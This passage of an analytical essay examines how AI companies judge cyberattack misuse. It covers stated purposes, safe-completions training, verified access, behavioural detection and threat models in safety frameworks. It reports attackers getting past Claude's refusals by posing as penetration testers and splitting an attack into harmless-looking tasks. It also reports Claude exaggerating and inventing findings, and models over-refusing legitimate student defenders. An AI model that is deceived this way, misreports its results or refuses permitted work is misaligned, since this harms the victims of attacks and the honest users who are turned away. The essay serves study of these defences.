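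OpenAI was probably right to publish, but it could have protected the residents better by saying in the headline that the audience was tiny. It could also have stated separately how confident it was about the operators' location, employer and purpose. An outside researcher with no stake in data centres could have reviewed the users' instructions, which readers cannot see.

### The interests of those who attribute

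People who accuse an attacker of lying about a motive are rarely neutral, because those with access to the evidence usually have something at stake. In *Volt Typhoon*, the Chinese center accused American agencies of inventing a threat to win larger budgets, and security companies of doing so to win contracts. It pointed out that the agencies' leaders had testified to Congress about the group on 31 January 2024, five days before the president's budget request was due. The request for CISA later rose by $103 million, or less than 4%, to $3 billion. The center also had an interest in clearing the Chinese government.

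| Who inferred the motive | What they inferred | What they could gain | What makes the inference more credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | Spying disguised as extortion | Publicity for its security products | It claimed only moderate confidence in the link to MuddyWater |
| Merck's insurers | A hostile act by the Russian state | Not paying almost $700 million | US prosecutors later alleged that Russian officers were responsible |
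| CISA and its partners | Preparation for sabotage | Larger budgets | Canada's agency joined the warning but judged the direct threat to Canada to be lower |
| China's virus response center | Ordinary crime | Clearing the Chinese government | It listed its samples and addresses, so others could check them |
| OpenAI | An attempt to weaken American AI | Discrediting opponents of data centres | It reported almost no engagement |

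An accuser's interest is a reason to check an accusation but not to reject it, since people with something to gain are often right. It helps to look for statements that go against the accuser's interest. OpenAI's story would have been more dramatic without the low engagement, so that finding deserves more trust than the company's account of the operators' purpose.

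## Can an AI company rely on what a user says the work is for?

A programmer repairing an application and a thief trying to break into it may send an AI model the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". Either user could add "I am a security researcher", which takes a few seconds to type whether or not it is true, so the claim does little to distinguish them.

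Some users tell an AI model the truth about harmful work, like the one who had ChatGPT edit reports on silencing Chinese dissidents. But a user who expects the truth to lead to a refusal has good reason to lie.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

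Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the operators said that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was testing a client's defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. The deception worked until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

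Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Outsiders have reason to be less sure, because Anthropic named no victims, published no malware samples or server addresses, and did not explain what pointed to China. They also cannot check its estimate of Claude's share of the work, which it inferred from the pace and volume of requests. Anthropic gave other researchers something to test when it described a Russian espionage case in September 2026, because it named the malware and connected the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a group that others already track.

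The evidence that the motive was espionage is stronger than the evidence that China was responsible. The operators had Claude sort one technology company's data by its intelligence value and apparently passed their access to other teams afterwards. An extortionist would have cared more about what the victim would pay to keep private. Anthropic also reported, against its own interest, that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

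### An extortionist who collected rewards

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In 2026, Anthropic banned a data thief suspected of being an affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group. The thief claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the thief had also robbed and extorted. Anthropic does not say that it confirmed the payments. The thief also appeared to gather other people's bug reports to help plan attacks.

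If the claim is true, the thief was both an attacker and a researcher. Knowing the motive would not help to tell the two activities apart, because the thief wanted money from both the bounties and the extortion. The activities differ in permission, since a bounty programme allows outsiders to look for certain flaws and report them, but not to copy customers' records and threaten to publish them. An AI company that looked only at the session in which the thief wrote up a flaw would have seen ordinary, useful work.

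### Judging the stated purpose

Changing the words around a request can change whether a model helps. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests to copy files, probably containing passwords, from a company's cloud storage and then clear the activity logs. Only the introductions differed, but three leading models refused one request and complied with the other. An attacker who gets a refusal can rewrite the introduction and try again.

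Models can also refuse honest users. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals.

| Prompts | Share refused |
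|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Mentioning permission, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| The same prompts after researchers removed the mention | 13.7% |
| Never mentioning permission | 11.6% |

Saying that the work was authorised made refusal more likely. Most of the difference in refusal rates disappeared when the researchers removed the mention of permission. It is therefore mostly not because students mentioned permission when their requests already looked suspicious, though that may explain a small part of it. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often make them falsely. They report that models refused half of the prompts that both mentioned permission and contained a suspicious word, but that figure is unreliable because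 the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

The refusals were most common where defenders needed detailed help. Models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, while an AI agent defending a network on its own may fail. An attacker can avoid refusals by using a model without such restrictions.

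Newer studies show that the effect of a claimed profession depends on the model. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that unverifiable claims of legal authority made four small open-weight models refuse harmless questions more often. The same claim had a much weaker effect in German than in French. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) found that, on questions about eating disorders, a false claim to be a professional made the Chinese model Qwen much more willing to give advice but hardly affected Google's Gemma. The same kind of claim can therefore lead one model to help liars and another to turn away real lawyers and clinicians.

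A stated purpose is still useful when it counts against the user. Few honest people say they want to rob a company, so saying it is good evidence of bad intent, though the user may be joking. Anthropic refuses requests with stated malicious intent even from customers whose identity it has checked. This rule rarely affects honest users, but it only catches attackers who admit their intent.

### Why an accurate classifier flags mostly honest users

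An AI company could train a classifier, a program that sorts requests into categories, to estimate intent from everything the user writes. Suppose 100,000 people ask for security help in a month, 100 of them are attackers, and the classifier flags 95% of the attackers and only 2% of the honest users. It would flag 95 attackers and 1,998 honest people, so more than 95% of the flagged users would be honest.

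The table shows what happens with better classifiers and with a second check on everyone the original classifier flagged. All the rates are invented.

| Method | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged users who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 95% of attackers and 2% of honest users | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Flags 99% of attackers and 1% of honest users | 99 | 999 | 9% |
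| Flags 95% of attackers and 0.1% of honest users | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| The 95% and 2% classifier, then a check that keeps 90% of attackers and 1% of honest users | 86 | 20 | 81% |

The second check works so well here only because its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. But in practice, a professional who breaks into clients' networks to test their security will look like an attacker to both.

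It may still make sense to block people who are probably honest. If each blocked user loses $50 worth of time, the classifier in the top row costs honest users about $100,000 a month, and blocking is worthwhile if stopping an attacker prevents more than about $1,050 of damage on average. If blocked users include defenders responding to a break-in, and the average loss is $5,000, stopping an attacker must prevent more than about $105,000 of damage on average. Blocking also prevents less damage if attackers can get the same help from another model.

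Anthropic deliberately gave the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model a "safety margin", which blocks many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin is larger than on earlier models. Anthropic also decided to block most penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a client's defences), exploit development and bug bounty work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

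### Judging the answer

An AI company can avoid guessing the user's intent by judging how much harm an answer could do, whoever asked for it. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe-completions, for GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates it with two versions of a question about the electrical circuit needed to set off fireworks material. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give specifications even for the innocent-sounding version, but offered safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and a blank formula.

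OpenAI trains the model in two stages. It starts with example answers that show the model when to answer fully, when to give only general guidance and when to decline and suggest alternatives. The model then produces its own answers, and automated graders score each one from 0 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The model's reward is the two scores multiplied together. With invented scores for a borderline request, the calculation might look like this:

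| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model learns to prefer the general explanation. If the full instructions were clearly dangerous, their safety score and reward would both be 0, however helpful they were.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and the other to use safe-completions. The safe-completions model gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear. On openly malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model only refused.

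Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The gains from o3 to GPT-5 were larger in places, but those two models differ in many other ways, so the gains can't all be attributed to the training method. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and its automated graders applied its own safety policy. The safe-completions model did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illegal behaviour, a category that includes hacking, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

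Other researchers have also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps a model's decision about when to refuse but steers its refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives.

The main objection to OpenAI's policy is that an honest expert and a criminal get the same general answer. That answer is enough for someone curious about how burglars work, but a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous may need the details the model withholds. The policy also still depends partly on stated purpose, since the model should refuse someone who announces a plan to cause harm, even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

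Linder and colleagues try to account for both harm and benefit to defenders. They rate a request by how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much damage the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. For example, they rate a request for ways to start a script automatically on Windows as less risky than a similar request about a Cisco network device, because administrators often do this on Windows and antivirus software would probably notice an attacker doing it. Human experts made the ratings and sometimes disagreed, so a company would need to automate the process before using it on millions of requests.

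Rating one request at a time also fails against attackers who split their work into harmless-looking pieces. Linder and colleagues cite the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as an example and acknowledge that their method needs other safeguards.

### Verifying the user

OpenAI and Anthropic now give more help with security work to people who prove their identity. OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak Access. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The article described a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. The table combines OpenAI's current rules with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

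| Level of access | Who may apply | Kind of work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, testing repairs | Identity, intended use, risk |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security assessments, controlled research on flaws | Separate approval, and another for the newest specialised model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work |
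| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of a real testing team or firm, background checks on staff |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar | Detailed review together with the US government |

Verification makes lying harder. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and show a recent contract, report or client reference. The checks also give the AI company a name it can ban or report.

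Access applications do not establish what an applicant will do next. Applicants describe their own work, and an in-house testing team applying for Red Team Access itself confirms that someone with authority approves each test. Users therefore state their purpose on an application form instead of in a prompt, and a false statement on the form carries more risk. A criminal may not bother, but an intelligence service can set up a genuine company and wait a year, just as it can refuse a ransom. Anthropic says it considers the risk that access "could be compelled" or capabilities diverted, and takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This makes it harder for a state's front company to get access, but it may also exclude honest firms because of where they are based or whom they serve.

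The data thief could have been a plausible applicant for Anthropic's Defense Access. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters to apply and tells applicants to check that links to their bounty profiles work. Two genuine bounty rewards would have looked like evidence of good faith.

Verification also makes users' accounts worth stealing, because a thief would gain the trust given to the owner. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that must be present at login. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys from Defense Access members on 15 December.

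How much verification helps an honest user depends on the level of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced attack tasks, such as getting around login checks. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue therefore added almost nothing for this kind of work. Nearly all requests in the test look like attacks, so the 1.5% does not show how often ordinary defenders are refused.

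Independent researchers are at a disadvantage. OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, currently refuse less only with Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Anthropic also limits individuals to its lowest level of verified access, though some get it quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter about software security, describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and who had verified access within three hours. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic may favour people with published work and ties to a known organisation. If so, the students in Campbell and colleagues' competition might wait longer than an established consultant, even though they were doing nothing wrong.

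### Judging behaviour across sessions

An AI company can also look at what a user does over hours or weeks. This is how Anthropic caught the operators of the November 2025 campaign, whose individual requests looked legitimate. A company can infer little from one request to check a password, but a user who checks hundreds of passwords on several unrelated organisations' networks, copies their databases and sorts the contents by intelligence value is probably not testing a client's defences.

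But a pattern takes time to appear. By the time Anthropic intervened, the operators had already broken into a handful of targets. Anthropic has since said it is building systems to detect such attacks earlier. An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts, stolen keys or models from different companies, so no provider sees enough of it to recognise the pattern.

Honest security firms can set off the same alarms as attackers, because a realistic test imitates a real attack. Their AI agents may send thousands of requests, scan many networks and try stolen passwords. The AI company sees the break-in but not the contract that permits it, so it can help to have a reviewer ask a known firm for the contract.

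Watching for patterns also reduces users' privacy somewhat. Anthropic requires members of its verification programme to let it keep their data, and by default people may review conversations its automated systems flag. It exempts some organisations that already have permission to use its most capable models without data retention. Those organisations keep more of their information private, but Anthropic has less to examine if one of them, or someone using one of their accounts, turns out to be an attacker.

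### How each policy would treat three users

The table shows the estimated outcome of applying each policy on its own to a student in the defence competition, the November 2025 operators and the data thief. These estimates are not test results.

| Policy | Student defender | November 2025 operators | Data thief with bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the stated purpose | Full help | Full help | Full help |
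| Judge the answer | General help without some details | Help with small tasks that look harmless | Much the same help as the student |
| Verify the user | Help after a delay, if approved | None in their own names, but perhaps through a real firm or a stolen account | Possibly full help with defensive work |
| Judge behaviour | Help, with some risk of a false alarm | Help until a pattern appears | Help until the thefts stand out |

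Anthropic and OpenAI combine these policies, which makes sense because each fails in different cases. Judging the answer suits anonymous users, whose purpose nobody can check. Verification is worthwhile for details that companies would withhold from everyone if they judged only the answer. Behaviour matters most for verified users, since they can do the most damage.

A review of behaviour is probably the only check that would have caught the thief. The useful evidence would have been the bulk copying of customers' records, which no bounty programme is likely to allow, rather than anything the thief said about the work.

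## Do AI misuse policies depend on knowing attackers' motives?

An AI company can ban a user for copying a victim's customer records without knowing why the user wanted them. Motives matter more when the company decides in advance which attackers to prepare for. The leading AI companies record those decisions in safety frameworks, which explain how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. Each framework is based on a threat model, an account of who may attack, why, how and with what result.

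### The attackers in the frameworks

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the cyberattack thresholds of six member companies. It advises companies to state which intentions they assume attackers have, but the thresholds hardly mention intentions. The table uses the Forum's comparison for four companies and newer documents for Google and Anthropic.

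| Company | Attacker named in the cyber threshold | Aim given | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | None | Finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its current table | | |
| Google | None | None | Additional harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | None | Fraud, in one of three thresholds | Automated break-ins at well-protected companies, attacks on unknown flaws, or scams that do widespread economic damage |
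| Microsoft | From low-skilled people to well-resourced experts, depending on the level | None | Highly disruptive attacks or, at the top level, attacks on well-defended targets |
| OpenAI | None | None | Automated attacks on well-defended targets |

When companies describe attackers, they mostly rank them by skill and money. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons but leaves cyberattacks to other policies. It distinguishes people with a basic science education, teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and users backed by "top-tier states". It does not specify a motive for any of them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise refers to "low to medium resourced actors" in its weapons threshold.

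Anthropic has judged its own safeguards in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months about 50,000 outside contractors used Claude without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's risk report said that many of the vendors who supplied them could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", apparently one of the less capable classes in its scheme. Anthropic did not need to know whether any contractor wanted a weapon to judge what kind of attacker could have got through.

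The Forum says that most frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and rarely discuss state hackers, although state hackers may be able to do the most harm. It suggests this is because state hackers gain less from AI and may pay more attention to international norms. The point about norms is an assumption about motive, and the Forum's own example of a worst-case attack, NotPetya, is evidence against it if US prosecutors are right that Russian officers carried it out.

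OpenAI's thresholds do not depend on attackers' motives because they describe only what a model can do and to which targets. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, its highest cyber threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reached that conclusion without needing to know who would use Astra or why. The thresholds may change, because OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

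Motive also matters when a company decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses threat models to estimate how likely severe harm is once a model is in use, and that likelihood depends partly on how many people want to cause such harm.

Governments sometimes rely on intent much more directly than the companies' thresholds do. In its warning about Volt Typhoon, the United States named both an attacker (China) and an aim (sabotage in a crisis or war).

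### How a misread motive could spread

A disguised attack can affect an AI company's safeguards in three steps. First, an analyst records a spy's attack as crime because of a fake ransom note. Second, the case goes into the totals that companies use to see who is attacking. The Frontier Model Forum recommends Mandiant's annual report as a source for threat models, and AI companies also supply their own data. Anthropic gave Verizon eleven months of records on accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). Third, the totals influence the safeguards. Google says that a record of frequent attempted misuse would justify stronger safeguards, and a record of little misuse would justify weaker ones.

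The error can also grow from year to year. Suppose criminals and spies each run 160 accounts on an AI service every year, and investigators catch 160 accounts a year. If investigators spend half their effort looking for spies, half the accounts they catch belong to spies. A quarter of the spies they catch are disguised well enough to be recorded as criminals. The company divides each year's effort according to the previous year's records, so undercounting spies one year reduces the effort spent looking for them the next.

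| Year | Effort spent on spies | Spies caught | Spies recorded as spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 38% | 60 | 45 |
| 3 | 28% | 45 | 34 |
| 4 | 21% | 34 | 25 |

By the fourth year, the company devotes about a fifth of its effort to countering spies, who still run half of the malicious accounts. Its records seem to justify this because they show a decline in spying.

A real company would probably not follow the records so mechanically. Google also considers how severe past incidents were, and one serious case of spying could outweigh a hundred petty frauds. The documents show that each step is possible, but they don't show that any company has weakened a safeguard because of a disguised case. The error also matters less for safeguards that apply to everyone. Anthropic's most capable models block requests to develop ransomware, whether from a gang or from a spy posing as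 one.

### What 832 banned accounts showed

Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each user had done, and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

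They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a case would still count when one part was missing or unclear. Their example is a beginner who accidentally produces a working program that spreads from computer to computer. With invented marks out of 10, the beginner might get 0 for intent, 8 for Claude's contribution and 7 for possible impact. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 15 out of 30. Anthropic therefore built its score to work even when the user's motive is unknown or not malicious.

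The main findings were:

- The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.
- Most users wanted help preparing attacks, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.
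- Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation.
- The number of techniques a user tried was an equally poor guide. So was the choice between the chat interface, the programming tool Claude Code and direct access for software.

Guru and colleagues conclude that high-risk attackers are now separated from low-risk ones by orchestration, meaning how well they connect AI agents and tools so that the agents can carry out the stages of an attack largely on their own. Their main example is GTG-1002, the group whose spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users.

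The evidence that skill predicts little is stronger than the evidence for orchestration. ATT&CK has no entries for orchestration, so the study could not count it across the 832 accounts, and the conclusion about orchestration rests mostly on GTG-1002. The result for lateral movement is partly circular, because the score gives that technique one of the highest weights. Even the result for skill may partly reflect how the accounts were selected. If investigators looked less closely at unskilled users who achieved nothing alarming, the study would miss many low-skill, low-risk users and understate how well skill predicts risk.

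### Can intent replace skill?

In September 2026, three months after the study, Anthropic wrote that the main difference between state and non-state attackers "is no longer sophistication but intent". This is compatible with the study, since orchestration could show how dangerous attackers are while intent shows what kind they are. But Anthropic also reported two things that weaken the link between orchestration and harm. Orchestration had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download tools such as PentAGI that supply much of it, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it described.

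Intent therefore became the main difference because the other differences shrank, not because it became easier to establish. Intent also doesn't separate states from other attackers. North Korea's state hackers steal money, as criminals do, and a lone hacktivist may want the same result as a hostile government.

Intent is useful when many of an attacker's choices suggest the same motive. For example, Anthropic reports that GTG-20006, a group it connects to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, scanned e-mail and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system functioned. When it took over WhatsApp accounts, it turned off read receipts so that the owners would not notice. A thief might have done any one of these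 things, but spying explains all of them much better. However, the group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency, which a criminal could have sold.

### A group that fits no class

The Changsha group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, which included undergraduates, made choices that suggest different motives. One of the undergraduates had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations, took personal data on students from an education company, and got into a retailer's live systems.

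Thirteen AI agents collected public material on a schedule, including US military contract notices. Other software scored the results, summarised them in the style of intelligence reports and sent them to a portal for distribution. The distribution is the best evidence that the group was working for somebody, because students practising their skills would have little need to circulate intelligence digests.

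All the victims of the group's hands-on break-ins were inside China, which suggests otherwise. But Anthropic also says that the group retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic does not explain how, and the group's automated tools may have taken the records without a hands-on intrusion. If the group did break into the agency, the case for espionage is stronger than the emphasis on Chinese victims implies.

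The group would be hard to place in the companies' frameworks. Its students might fit Amazon's description of a moderately skilled attacker, but its tools found previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which used to suggest a well-funded team. Anthropic calls the group an espionage operation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described it as two Chinese undergraduates running an "exploit foundry", although Anthropic had said only that two of the operators were undergraduates. One reader could therefore count the case as state spying and another as the work of amateurs with good AI, and they would prepare for different attackers.

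Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring without settling whether the members were contractors, freelance sellers or ambitious students. Those measures would have been right in any of these cases, but a government considering sanctions would need to know which case applied.

### What provider reports leave out

Both of Anthropic's publications describe only people it caught. The 832 accounts are a subset of those it investigated and banned, and Anthropic does not give the total. Neither these accounts nor the hand-picked cases in the September report can show how common misuse is or what share of it comes from states.

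Missed attackers distort these records, as they do the list of known false flags. If 900 criminals and 100 spies misuse a company's AI service, and the company catches half of the criminals but only a tenth of the spies, its records will contain 450 criminals and 10 spies. Spies would make up about 2% of the records but 10% of the attackers. To correct for this, the company would need to know its detection rates, which it cannot calculate without knowing whom it missed.

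The same accounts can also appear in more than one publication. Verizon's 2026 report used eleven months of Anthropic's data, and Guru and colleagues added a twelfth month for their own study. A policymaker who read both might take them as independent evidence of how attackers use AI, when much of it comes from the same accounts.

Providers have interests too. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the September report appeared while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. The timing makes outside checks more valuable, though it does not make the cases less accurate. Anthropic helps by publishing some of the attackers' internet addresses and domains, which other investigators can look for in their own records.

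### Which decisions need a motive?

The best argument for basing misuse policy on capability, target and consequence is that attackers cannot change these by lying about themselves. Before anyone uses a model, a company can test whether it finds unknown flaws. The company can also see when a user is copying thousands of customers' records, and those customers are harmed whether the user is a thief or a spy.

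A policy based only on capability, regardless of who is asking, will refuse some defenders, because they need many of the same capabilities as attackers. Companies have added verified access for this reason. Such a policy also ignores how likely an attack is. Suppose that two capabilities could each help someone cause $1 billion of damage. If many criminals want to use the first and there is a 5% chance that one succeeds, the expected loss is $50 million. If hardly anyone wants to use the second and the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 million. A company with limited staff should work on the first, but it needs some idea of attackers' motives to know that.

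AI misuse policy usually needs only a rough idea of attackers' motives. Misreading a few cases would not reverse a fifty-fold difference in how often two motives appear. Misreading is more dangerous with rare attackers who can do great harm, because a few cases with disguised motives may be most of the evidence about them.

People who favour motive-based policy also argue that deterrence, sanctions and forecasts of escalation depend on knowing attackers' motives. To deter an attacker, a government has to know whom to threaten, and it has to threaten something the attacker cares about. A ban on paying ransoms might discourage gangs that attack for money, but it would not have discouraged the people behind NotPetya if, as prosecutors allege, their ransom demand was a ruse. Freezing foreign bank accounts may matter a great deal to a hacker who steals on the side and very little to a salaried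 officer who never travels.

Forecasts of escalation depend on motive most of all, because access like Volt Typhoon's could serve either spying or preparation for war. Measuring the intruders' capabilities will not show which explanation is correct.

The table sorts some common decisions by whether a different motive should change them.

| Decision | Would a different motive change it? | Evidence that matters most |
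|---|---|---|
| Block a request to write ransomware | No | What the program would do |
| Ban a user who steals records | No | What the user did |
| Decide how strongly to protect a model from theft | Partly | Who could steal it, and who would want to |
| Choose which kinds of misuse to work on first | Partly | Possible harm, and how many people want to cause it |
| Impose sanctions | Often | Who was responsible, and what they would hate to lose |
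| Forecast whether an intrusion will lead to conflict | Yes | Choice of victims, behaviour over time, political events |

Google considers attackers' motives when deciding how to protect its models from theft, but it does not rely on them entirely. It accepts that state hackers might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks. It still recommends a level of security aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, because automated defences could limit the damage from a theft and stronger security would slow its research. Someone could agree with Google about what states want but disagree with its recommendation, arguing that states would do more harm with the model than Google expects.

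Companies could also make their records less vulnerable to disguised motives by having analysts record the suspected motive separately from what the attacker did, whom they targeted and what damage resulted. Analysts could give the motive a confidence level or enter "unknown." If somebody later exposed the disguise, the company could correct that one entry and update its counts. Safeguards based on the other entries would not need to change.
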